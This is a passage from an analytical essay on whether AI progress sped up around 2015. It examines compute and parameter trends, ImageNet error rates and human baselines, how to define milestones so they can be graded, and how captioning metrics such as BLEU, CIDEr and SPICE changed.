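Such a rule will always pick out a group. If the logarithms follow a single bell curve, 22% of models will lie above that threshold by chance. From 2016 on, 19 of the 79 models, or 24%, were large-scale, which is about what one trend with ordinary scatter would produce. With a lower threshold of 0.54, 39% of models pass, compared with the 29% a bell curve predicts, which is weak evidence of a real cluster of large-scale models.

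The AI researcher Stella Biderman raised this problem when Jsevillamol, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) posted a summary of the work, *Compute Trends Across Three eras of Machine Learning*, on the forum LessWrong. It looked to her as if they had taken a handful of the most expensive models each year and relabelled them. She asked why the large language models Turing NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch Transformers were not in the group, and suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to wildly different conclusions.

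Sevilla replied that it was reasonable to be suspicious and described the selection as "half intuition and half convenience". Thirteen models could reasonably go in either group. But Sevilla stood by the distinction because companies had suddenly raised their budgets for a few flagship projects around 2016. AlphaGo Zero was roughly estimated to have cost $35 million in 2017, and the language model GPT-3 $4.6 million in 2020.

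The team later tried three thresholds. The doubling time of the large-scale group moved only from 10.3 months to 11.6, and that of ordinary models from 6.0 to 6.7. This answers part of Biderman's objection, since the growth rates do not depend much on the threshold. It does not show that there are two groups, because splitting a single group at three thresholds could also give similar growth rates. The cost estimates are better evidence for a separate kind of project. They also point to a small number of unusual purchases, one of which cost several times as much as a leading language model three years later.

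### Other estimates of compute growth

The dispute over large-scale models explains why earlier estimates were so far apart. In OpenAI's 2018 analysis, Amodei and Hernandez found that compute doubled every 3.4 months, based on 15 systems. In 2021, Lyzhov added seven later models and found that growth had nearly stalled, with compute taking more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier, while at OpenAI's rate it would have used over 500 times as much.

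AlphaGo Zero accounts for much of both results because it comes near the end of OpenAI's series, where it makes the line steeper, and at the start of Lyzhov's comparison, where it makes the line flatter. Sevilla and colleagues used their own data for roughly the same years and found a doubling time of 3.7 months for all models together, close to OpenAI's figure. Without the large-scale models, the doubling time was 4.5 months.

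They saw two readings. In one, a single trend rose quickly until the end of 2017 and then slowed a little. In the other, a few expensive models split off from the ordinary trend in late 2015, while the rest continued along it. They favoured the second because it fitted the later data better and because they thought funding had changed sharply. In neither reading did progress permanently speed up in 2015.

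Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as much data. It found that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval from 3.7 to 4.6. Epoch AI compared a plain exponential with one whose slope changes, one with a sudden break and a hyperbola. The plain exponential scored best on the BIC, which penalises extra fitted quantities. However, the changing-slope curve beat it in 42% of resampled datasets and the curve with a break in 46%, so Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration. The best-fitting date for either change was December 2018, but the intervals ran from 2013 to 2023, so these data give no particular reason to choose 2015.

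Epoch AI found strong evidence that compute growth slowed for models that were among the ten largest when they appeared. Their compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period and about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. One possible reason is that experiments before 2018 were small for the computers available, so developers could expand quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI was not confident of that explanation, and the date and size of the slowdown depend on the method.

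Later figures fit the same steady growth. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which covered more than 3,000 models in September 2025, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth at 4.1-fold a year. It also reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Together these account for growth of about 2.6-fold a year, so the rest of the increase in training compute must have come from other sources, such as longer training runs.

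xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the record grew about 4.3-fold a year between the two. Sevilla and colleagues found the same rate for ordinary models from 2010 to 2022.

Epoch AI no longer relies on the 2015 break. Its summary, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), calls the division into three eras one of the paper's more speculative contributions and refers readers to a newer analysis.

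### Parameter counts

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the weights. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* collected parameter counts for 139 systems from 1952 to 2021. The counts doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 onwards in every field, and the arrival of deep learning in 2011 and 2012 did not visibly change the trend.

Somewhere between 2016 and 2018, the doubling time for language models then fell from about a year and a half to between four and eight months. The study's evidence for this change is weak because the slopes were read off the graph by eye and the sample favours large, recent models. Still, the change clearly came after 2015, and the image classifiers and Atari-playing programs that made the news that year belong to other fields.

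Parameter counts are also a poor guide to progress across different designs. Some large networks use only a fraction of their parameters on any one input, so they can have far more parameters than an ordinary network without needing more compute to train. Compute for notable language models grew quickly too, increasing 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, according to Epoch AI. Among the largest language models, however, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around 2020. This suggests that language modeling started with small models and caught up with the rest of AI.

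### ImageNet errors by year

The evidence so far concerns inputs. For results, the best-known series is the error rate of each year's winning entry in the ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the rest come from the contest's own results. The last column measures each year's improvement in halvings, so a year in which the error fell by half scores 1.

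| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.49 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.91 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.41 |

Image recognition improved most in 2012 if progress is measured in percentage points of error, and by that measure it had almost stopped improving by 2016. Halvings of the error rate are a fairer measure of pace, and they show the largest improvement in 2015.

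The 2015 gain did not start a faster trend. The error rate halved 0.65 times a year in the three years up to 2014 and 0.52 times a year in the three years after. The extra gain in 2015 equalled about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Some of the later slowdown may come from wrong labels in the test. If about 5 labels in 1,500 are wrong, as Russakovsky and colleagues found, they could account for up to a seventh of the errors that remained in 2017.

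The break in 2012 looks much larger. The winning error fell five times as fast that year as the year before, and the faster pace lasted until 2015. But the earlier trend comes from a single interval, 2010 to 2011, before the contest's categories were fixed. The series is consistent with a change of pace in 2012 but is too short to establish one.

### Speech, handwriting and language

In speech recognition, deep networks brought a sudden improvement in 2011, after error rates for conversational speech had begun to level off. By 2016 Microsoft's system got 6.3% of words wrong on a standard set of telephone calls. Specialists had expected the change. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2009 workshop on deep learning for speech and a 2012 joint paper in which four leading laboratories agreed that deep networks would bring major advances. Brooks noticed better speech recognition at the end of 2015 partly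 because a change that was several years old had reached ordinary products.

Progress on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, had already slowed. The best systems got about 0.7% of digits wrong in 1998 and 0.4% five years later. The next halving, to about 0.2%, took at least another decade. This slowdown also appears on a logarithmic scale, unlike the flattening of ImageNet accuracy. With so few errors left, many on digits that are hard for people to read, the benchmark had little room to show an acceleration.

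Gains on images and speech were sudden, but results on text were mixed. Accuracy on question answering and on recognising paraphrases had risen steadily for about a decade, and by 2016 neural networks had not lifted it above that trend. In translation, people rated Google's 2016 neural system far above the one it replaced, but its scores on BLEU, a formula that counts words and phrases shared with a human translation, were unremarkable.

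### Papers, patents and an index of benchmarks

Individual benchmarks saturate, so it is hard to track a field with any one of them for long. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), Douglas and Verstyuk combined 8,858 task-dataset pairs into one index, much as a stock index combines share prices. They also counted AI papers and patents. All these measures grew exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, and the benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years.

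They explain the slower rate with a standard formula from economics,

Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to capital. For American research organisations it is about 0.2, a figure they took from economic statistics and did not fit to the AI data. If computing power doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or 15%, in that time. It takes five such steps, or ten years, to double.

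The same formula connects the faster growth of benchmark results to the compute trends. Douglas and Verstyuk's K covers all American computing, but compute for AI training grew much faster from 2010. Dividing its doubling time of roughly six months by 0.2 gives a doubling time of about 30 months for output, at the lower end of what they found for benchmarks. If this is right, results should have sped up soon after compute did, between 2010 and 2012. Patents sped up then and have grown about as fast as the benchmark measures since 2012, but papers did not speed up in that period.

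The index rises when researchers add new benchmarks as well as when systems improve, so a growing field can push it up. It also treats accuracy and error differently. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as a 5.6% improvement, but the same change reported as a fall in error from 10% to 5% counts as 50%. The fit relies on only 14 yearly values, and Douglas and Verstyuk did not compare it with a curve that bends in 2015. They also note that benchmark results and patents have grown faster in recent years. Their work makes a dramatic break in 2015 less plausible but does not rule out a modest one.

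### The move from universities to companies

Machine learning may have changed pace around 2015 because research moved from universities to companies. Academics are rewarded for novel papers, while companies gain from systems that work, so companies may choose problems that matter more in practice. They can also pay for far more computing. Aviation may be a precedent, since aircraft improved quickly once an industry replaced a small circle of inventors.

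Spending undoubtedly shifted toward AI. Douglas and Verstyuk found that the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, was equal to 3% of total American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. The expensive models that began with AlphaGo came from large companies. Google won the ImageNet contest in 2014 and Microsoft won it in 2015, the two years with the most halvings.

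It is less clear that the move made AI itself progress faster. Industry can speed up a technology's adoption without speeding up its improvement. Hypertext, text with links to other text, existed for years before the World Wide Web brought it to millions of people in the 1990s, and the early web's links did little that older programs could not. Solar power grew from a much-promoted idea into a large business with only faint signs of a change in how fast its price fell. People outside the field could similarly have experienced 2015 as the moment when a method from universities reached their phones.

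Company money is a good explanation for the jump in the most expensive training runs in late 2015, but it cannot explain why compute began to grow faster around 2010. University groups were still producing many of the leading results at that time, and the Toronto team that won ImageNet in 2012 was academic. Of the researchers who answered the 2016 survey, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some working in both. ImageNet progress also slowed again after 2015, even though companies kept spending.

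The table sets out the pattern in each measure and the date it suggests.

| Measure | Pattern | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' impressions (Grace and colleagues) | Change of pace | Unclear |
| Training compute, all notable models (Sevilla and colleagues) | Change of pace | 2010–2012 |
| Training compute, record-setting models (Sevilla and colleagues) | Jump, with the same slope afterwards | September 2015 |
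| Training compute, ten largest models (Epoch AI) | Change of pace, to slower growth | About 2018 |
| Parameters, all fields (Epoch AI) | Neither | – |
| Parameters, language models (Epoch AI) | Change of pace, weak evidence | 2016–2018 |
| ImageNet error, in halvings | Change of pace, from a very short earlier record | 2012 |
| Speech recognition error | Jump | 2011 |
| Index of benchmarks (Douglas and Verstyuk) | Neither, though recent growth is somewhat faster | – |
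| AI patents (Douglas and Verstyuk) | Change of pace | 2012 |

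## How to define a milestone so that observers can agree when it is reached

A milestone needs a date so that people can grade predictions of it, even though nobody can date a change of pace to the day. The date depends heavily on the definition. For example, machines reached human level on ImageNet in February 2015 by one definition and around 2020 by another that is at least as reasonable.

### The parts of a definition

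A usable definition specifies six things. The questions in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues are useful examples because they specify some of these and leave others open. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives their full wording.

- The task, including the range of inputs. One survey item was about translating "most types of text", so a program that handles news well and poetry badly might pass or fail.
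- The people compared with. The AI Index report describes a Google program that graded prostate cancer samples with 70% accuracy, against an average of 61% for the pathologists in the study. It was more accurate than eight of ten high-performing pathologists, so it had beaten the typical specialist but not the best.
- The conditions and resources, such as time, tools, practice and cost. The survey's laundry item required a machine to fold as fast as the median clothing-store employee but set no limit on price.
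- The measure and the pass mark. On VQA, a test of answering questions about pictures, people score well below 100%, partly because paraphrases and misspellings count against them. A machine could gain on them just by phrasing its answers in the usual way.
- The evidence, meaning who runs the test, on how many items, and whether the developers could have seen them. One survey item required a synthetic voice that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor, but it did not specify how many listeners or recordings.
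- Whether it is enough that the result is possible, or whether somebody has to demonstrate it in public.

The survey defined milestones by feasibility, and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. This has an advantage, since a laundry robot might be feasible for years before anyone bothers to build one. But whoever grades the prediction has to judge what a lab could have done, and informed people can disagree about that indefinitely. A public demonstration comes later, but it is better for grading forecasts because everyone can check its date.

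### Rewriting a vague milestone

Another survey item was to transcribe speech in a variety of accents and a noisy environment "as well as a typical human can". It is hard to decide whether this has happened, even though the wording sounds precise.

1. Fix the task. "A variety of accents" becomes 20 named accents of English, and "a noisy environment" becomes café noise at a stated loudness. The test consists of 600 one-minute recordings that nobody has published.
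2. Choose the people. "A typical human" becomes the median of 30 fluent adults with normal hearing who do not transcribe for a living.
3. Set the conditions. Each person may replay a recording twice and has ten minutes to type. The program gets the same audio and no human help.
4. Choose the measure. Two professional transcribers who know the accent agree on a reference transcript. The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words and N is the number of words in the reference.
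5. Set the pass mark. "As well as" allows a tie, so the program passes if its error rate is at most half a percentage point above the median person's, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference below that limit.
6. Specify the evidence. A group with no stake in the result runs the test once and publishes every transcript.
7. Choose possibility or demonstration. Here the date of the milestone is the day the group publishes a pass.

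The prediction now reads: "By 31 December 2030, an independent group will publish a test in which a program, working alone, transcribes these 600 recordings about as accurately as the median of 30 fluent adults." The details of the test go in an appendix.

The new version is more precise but narrower, since it does not cover Hindi or speech in a moving car. It also depends on a test, so a forecaster could be right about the technology and still lose because nobody paid for one. One remedy is to name a panel in advance that will decide the question if no test has taken place by the deadline.

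### Where the 5% human error on ImageNet came from

Kaiming He and colleagues described their 4.94% error in February 2015 as the first published result to surpass humans on the ImageNet challenge. They clearly defined the task and the measure, but their comparison relied on little data about human performance.

The 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet was the score of one person, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The AI Index report warns in a footnote that one annotator does not represent a large population, but its list of milestones simply gives human error as about 5%.

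Karpathy used a web page that showed each photograph beside all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category. Each image took about a minute on average, though dog breeds and bird species could take several minutes. Karpathy had practised first, so the baseline measures what a person can do after a lot of study, and a typical person would have done much worse.

The organisers would have needed one person to label about 42,000 of the 100,000 test images, instead of 1,500, to measure that person's error to within the network's lead of 0.16 percentage points. At a minute per image, that would take 700 hours.

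The comparison also set one person against a team of networks. Kaiming He and colleagues combined six networks, and Ioffe and Szegedy averaged six. The best single network from He's group had an error of 5.71% and did not pass. People also do better together. The organisers' two annotators both labelled 204 of the images, and both failed on only five. If a pair of people gets credit whenever either is right, their error is 2.4%. This rule is more generous than averaging, but the result shows how much depends on whether the definition allows teams.

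### What later studies of annotators found

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) remeasured human performance with five annotators and a different scoring rule. Each annotator or model got one guess per image, and the guess was correct if it named any category in the picture.

They objected to both of the usual measures. Top-1 accuracy allows one guess and accepts one label, so a model that answers "screen" for a photograph of a desk with a screen is marked wrong if the official label is "desk". Top-5 accuracy is too lenient in other cases. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can list all five and be sure of getting the point. Across 72 models, the median score under the new rule was 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5.

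To build the answer key, three annotators spent three months judging 182,597 predictions the models had made on about 40,000 images. All five annotators then trained on 3,000 other images, with 100 examples per category to consult, and wrote a guide to easily confused categories. Each then labelled 2,000 images over 28 days. Half the images came from ImageNet and half from a newer set, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had collected for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could.

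All five annotators scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models from early 2015 that had supposedly surpassed humans. Whether the best model available in 2020 surpassed humans depends on which people and which images are counted.

| Images and people compared | Human accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| All categories, median annotator | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| All categories, best annotator | 97.3% | 95.5% |
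| 590 categories of objects, median annotator | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Newer photographs, median annotator | 94.8% | 89.6% |

The model had matched the median annotator on the original images. Shankar and colleagues describe the latest models as on par with their best annotator, but their paired test found the annotator more accurate (p = 0.037). People were clearly more accurate on objects and on the newer photographs. Each annotator's accuracy differed by less than a point between the two sets of photographs, while every model lost 5 to 8 points on the newer set.

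The study's obvious weakness is that its annotators were among its authors, and three of them had helped write the answer key. They waited six months before training to let their memories fade. The two who had never seen the test images scored 95.7% and 97.3%, so memory is unlikely to explain the result, but five highly motivated researchers still don't represent people in general.

### What later studies of labels found

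*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* puts the share of wrong labels at about 12% of the 50,000 validation images, far above the organisers' estimate of 0.3%. About 8% of the images belong in a different ImageNet category, and nearly 4% fit none. Part of the gap probably arises because the organisers looked for wrong labels only among images that their annotator or Google's network had got wrong. They would have missed a wrong label if the annotator and the network had both included it among their five guesses.

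Other problems are matters of judgement. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that in nearly a third of photographs with several objects, the official label does not name what people consider the main object. A model then has to predict which object the labeller chose. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) combined five people's assessments of each proposed label and found no acceptable label for 3,163 images.

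Annotators disagree about how many images need more than one label. Their estimates range from 11% to 33%, depending partly on how closely they look. The 2026 team first labelled every visible object, including some only a few dozen pixels across, but later labelled only what a person notices immediately.

Better labels also change the comparison between models. With the 2026 labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6% accuracy, while EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. On images where the old label was wrong and one other category was correct, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. A likely reason is that EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes.

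Scoring conventions can matter more than labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the model LLaVA-OneVision in three ways, using the same images and old labels each time. It scored 43% when it had to choose from a list and any answer off the list counted as wrong. Replacing such answers with the nearest category raised the score to 53%. When the model named the object freely and a program matched its answer to a category, it scored 62%. A milestone defined only as "accuracy on ImageNet" would allow any of these methods.

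Kisel and colleagues also asked annotators to recheck images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with their careful new labels. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. Researchers now have to check human labels and model answers against each other, which makes it harder to treat human labels as the standard that machines must meet.

### Reporting standards for human baselines

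*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for what AI developers should report about tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. If a report compares a model with people, the developer should state how many took part, what qualifications they had and how it recruited them. It should also describe the conditions and resources, give the human scores, and list any differences between the human and model tests. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and provide another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

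Developers' reports did not yet fully meet the standard in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from that spring with the standard and found noticeable differences. It suggests that developers could improve their reports with little effort by adopting one another's best practices.

Kaiming He and colleagues would have met many of these requirements in 2015, because they described the annotator's training, sample and working conditions. Reporting rules help readers discount a weak human baseline, but a better baseline still needs funding.

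### The AI effect

People sometimes revise a criterion because a machine has met it. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. A well-known saying is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The historian Pamela McCorduck called the effect an "odd paradox" of the field, because other subjects absorb the successful programs and AI researchers keep only the unsolved problems. For example, reading printed text was a central problem of AI before it became an ordinary feature of office software.

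An experiment provides some evidence for a related effect. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Santoro and Monin had about 800 people read an article about either AI or trees, then rate how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes they thought machines lacked, such as morality and personality. This is only indirect evidence about how people judge a milestone, because the experiment measured ideas about human nature.

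Such a revision can be reasonable rather than biased. People may have valued a task because they assumed that only general intelligence could do it. When a narrow program succeeds, they learn that the assumption was wrong and have good reason to look for a better test.

### When a change of criterion is justified

A new criterion is justified if the old measure missed what people meant by it, and unjustified if the bar moved only because a machine cleared it. Four questions help to tell which has happened:

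1. Had people stated the measure's purpose before a machine passed?
2. Is there evidence, apart from the pass itself, that the measure misses that purpose?
3. Does the new criterion treat people and machines alike, so that the people in the baseline have to take the new test too?
4. Does it have a pass mark that is fixed before the next result?

A change that fails any of these tests deserves suspicion. Even a justified change applies only to later predictions, so the date recorded for the old milestone stands, and a forecaster who predicted it correctly still gets credit.

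Replacing top-5 accuracy with a measure that accepts any valid label is a justified change. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* points out that models were originally allowed five guesses because photographs often contain several objects. As the turtle example shows, the rule also rewards models that can't tell similar categories apart, which was not its purpose. Shankar and colleagues gave people the same test, so the people's scores can serve as the pass mark. They also suggest reporting results for objects separately from those for animals. That breakdown is useful, but it would not be a justified new definition of human level, because nobody had said beforehand that ImageNet was about objects, and the suggestion came after people had scored up to 99% on them.

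In the 1950s some computer scientists predicted that a machine would beat the world chess champion by 1967. Deep Blue did it in 1997, and critics objected that it had relied on brute force and not on genuine understanding. That objection doesn't show that the milestone was missed, because the prediction was about winning, and the match tested that. Human champions don't have to prove that they win by understanding, and "genuine understanding" had no defined standard for passing. The critics had a much better case against anyone who took the win as a sign of general intelligence, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

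## How the test for image captioning changed

A photograph has many good captions, so researchers have found it harder to agree on a test for captioning than for image classification. Between 2014 and 2026 they changed the scoring formula, the photographs, the length of the captions and the judges. Machines matched people on one of these tests in November 2014, on another in October 2020 and on a third in the winter of 2024–25.

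### How a captioning system of 2014 worked

In the Google system built by Vinyals and colleagues, an image network trained on ImageNet fed its output to a sentence generator. An extra layer between them turned that output into a list of 512 numbers. The system also represented each word as a list of 512 numbers, so the generator could take in a picture as if it were a word.

The generator was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from step to step. At each step,

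new memory = f × old memory + i × new content,

where f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its own previous output. They set how much it keeps and how much it adds. A third number of the same kind sets how much of the memory affects the next word.

The system wrote a caption in four steps:

1. The LSTM took in the picture once, before any words. Showing it the picture again at every step made the captions worse, because the network started to fit noise in the training images.
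2. The LSTM then took in a start marker and gave a probability to every word in its vocabulary, which consisted of the words that appeared at least five times in the training captions.
3. The program chose a word and fed it back in to get the probabilities for the next one.
4. It stopped when it chose the marker for the end of a sentence.

Always choosing the most probable next word can lead to a poor sentence. The program therefore used beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial captions, extends each by one word, and again keeps the best 20.

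The main training data came from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs with five captions each, written by different people. At first the team kept the image network's weights fixed and trained only the caption generator. When it later trained both together, the captions began to include correct colours, such as "a blue and yellow train". Keeping track of colour does little to help an ImageNet classifier, since a blue train and a red one belong to the same category.

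### How BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr score a caption

An automatic caption metric compares a caption with references, which are captions that people wrote for the same photograph. The calculation does not use the photograph. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) gives the formulas for the metrics that COCO's scoring server used.

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts how many of a caption's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also occur in a reference:

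BLEU-4 = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of word pairs that match, and so on. The factor b penalises short captions. It is 1 if the caption is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the caption.

Suppose the reference caption is "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court". One system writes "A giraffe standing on top of a green field", and another writes "A small child is waiting on a tennis court". *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) uses the reference and the giraffe caption, which are real COCO captions of two different photographs, to show the weakness of counting words. The caption about the child is invented.

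| Matches with the reference | Giraffe caption | Child caption |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Pairs | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Triples | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Runs of four | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.42 | 0 |

Both captions have nine words and the reference has ten, so the brevity penalty b is e^(1 − 10/9), or 0.895. The giraffe caption scores 0.895 × (6/9 × 4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) = 0.42, even though there is no giraffe in the picture. The good caption scores 0 because one of its fractions is zero, which makes the whole product zero. If we count only single words and pairs, the giraffe caption still scores higher, with 0.52 to the good caption's 0.33.

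In practice BLEU is less erratic than this, because the COCO server added up the matches over thousands of captions before calculating the score. It also used several references per photograph, which gave a good caption more chances to match. Human captions scored 0.217 on BLEU-4 against five references and 0.471 against forty.

METEOR pairs words in the caption with words in the reference one to one, counting synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. The score depends on how much of the caption matches and how much of the reference the caption covers, and it is lower if the matching words are scattered.

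CIDEr was designed for captions and gives more weight to informative words. The weight of a word or run of words is its share of the caption multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of photographs and n is the number whose references contain it. If "a" appears in the references for nearly every photograph, its weight is close to zero. If "giraffe" appears in those for 1 photograph in 100, the logarithm is 4.6. CIDEr then represents the caption and each reference as vectors of these weights and computes the cosine between them, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they have no weighted terms in common. The final score averages these cosines over all the references and over runs of one to four words.

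The COCO version also multiplies the score from each comparison by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in words between the lengths of the caption and the reference. A caption ten words longer than the reference therefore loses three quarters of its score.

### The 2015 COCO challenge

In spring 2015 COCO's organisers held a contest. Each team could submit captions for the test photographs up to five times, and the server compared them with reference captions that the teams could not see. The organisers also collected one extra human caption per photograph and scored these captions as another entry. Vinyals and colleagues report how the human captions ranked against 15 of the systems on each metric, with 40 references per photograph. The last column gives the conclusion a reader would have drawn in 2015 from that metric alone.

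| Measure | Humans' place among 16 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 13th | Most systems write better captions than people |
| ROUGE, another word-overlap metric | 11th | Most systems write better captions than people |
| CIDEr | 6th | The five best systems have passed people |
| METEOR | 3rd | The best systems are about level with people |
| Human judges | 1st | No system is close |

Anderson and colleagues, who used 1,000 of the test photographs, put humans 7th by CIDEr and 4th by METEOR.

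Some people read BLEU this way. In November 2014, John Platt of Microsoft wrote that his group's system had beaten humans "in terms of BLEU score", according to eWeek's *Microsoft Machine Learning Tech Adds Captions to Images* (2014).

The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They gave 255,000 judgements, with three workers answering each question. Their answers to two questions decided the contest: whether a caption was at least as good as a human one, and whether a person could have written it. Google and Microsoft Research shared first place.

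| Judges' assessment | Google | Microsoft Research | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as good as a human caption | 27.3% | 26.8% | 63.8% |
| Passed as human | 31.7% | 32.2% | 67.5% |
| Correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.14 | 4.84 |
| Detail, from 1 to 5 | 2.74 | 2.66 | 3.43 |
| Similar to a human description | 23.3% | 23.4% | 35.2% |

Human captions scored only about 64% and 68% on the two deciding questions, because the judges often preferred one person's caption to another's and mistook about a third of human captions for a machine's. A system as good as people would have had the same scores, but Google's scored less than half as high on each question.

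Vinyals and colleagues found a similar gap in their own tests on Flickr8k, a smaller set of photographs. Their original system scored 63 on BLEU-1, which counts only single words, and people scored 70. Raters gave the system's captions an average of 2.37 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the human captions 3.89.

The metrics underrated people because a system trained to choose probable words writes what most people would write, while each person has their own habits. Chen and colleagues found that almost everybody who captions a picture of an elephant uses the word "elephant", but people are much less consistent about an adjective such as "bright". Someone who mentions the bright light may therefore lose points even if their caption is better. The teams also tuned their systems to the metrics. Google's team reduced the beam from 20 partial captions to 3 because that gave the best CIDEr score, and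 no other change raised the score as much.

The original Google system often repeated its training data. About 80% of its top captions appeared there word for word, and the smaller beam reduced this to 60%. A repeated sentence can still be correct, since many photographs show a man throwing a frisbee in a park. But if a system can do well with stock sentences, its score is weak evidence that it could describe an unusual scene.

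### SPICE

SPICE, which Anderson and colleagues introduced in 2016, compares the content of captions instead of their wording. A program parses each caption into objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The reference about the tennis court yields six statements: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of it. The SPICE score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the caption's statements that match the references, and the share of the references' statements that the caption covers.

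This reverses the BLEU result. The giraffe caption shares no claims with the reference and scores 0. The child caption and the reference each make six claims, and two match (there is a court, and it is a tennis court). That is a third of the claims in each, so the score is 0.33. It would be higher if the program accepted "child" as a match for "girl".

For the 2015 contest entries, SPICE scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of captions that judges rated at least as good as a human's, compared with 0.53 for METEOR, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU-4. SPICE was also the only metric to rank human captions first. Anderson and colleagues fixed the formula before trying it on these entries, so they did not tune it to the result.

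These correlations are based on only 16 points, one of which represents the human captions, which the judges rated far above the rest. Much of SPICE's advantage probably comes from placing that one point correctly. On single captions from Flickr8k, SPICE's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.73 between human raters. SPICE also ignores grammar, so a bare list of the right objects and attributes could score well.

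Because SPICE checks claims separately, it can show what a system gets wrong. Microsoft's entry beat the human captions on colours, but no entry came close to them on numbers of objects, where people scored 0.095, Microsoft 0.033 and Google 0.005. The overall scores also confirm that stock sentences could compete in this contest. An entry called Nearest Neighbor, which reused captions from similar training photographs, scored 0.060, close to Google's 0.063.

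### nocaps and Microsoft's claim of human parity

COCO's photographs were chosen to show 80 kinds of object, and by 2018 systems scored far higher than people on them by CIDEr. One standard system scored 116 and people scored 85 (CIDEr is usually multiplied by 100, as here). *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018) tested such systems on 15,100 photographs containing nearly 400 kinds of object that COCO's captions rarely or never mention. Systems may learn to recognise these objects from labelled pictures, but the only human captions they may train on are COCO's.

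The system that had scored 116 on COCO scored 30 on photographs that contained only unfamiliar objects, where people scored 92. It misidentified a rifle as a baseball bat and a dolphin's fin as a bird. This was strong evidence that the COCO scores did not carry over to pictures in general.

However, Agrawal and colleagues showed the people who wrote the human baseline captions a list of the objects in each photograph, because one person in a pilot study had described a red panda as a brown rodent. The systems had to identify the objects themselves. People would probably have done worse without the list.

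In October 2020 Microsoft announced that a system had passed the human score. *VIVO* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2020) describes how it learned. It first trained on 1.7 million photographs labelled with the names of objects. The training program hid some of the names, and the network had to work them out from the picture and the remaining names. The system then learned from COCO's captions how to write sentences. The table compares its scores with people's on the nocaps test photographs.

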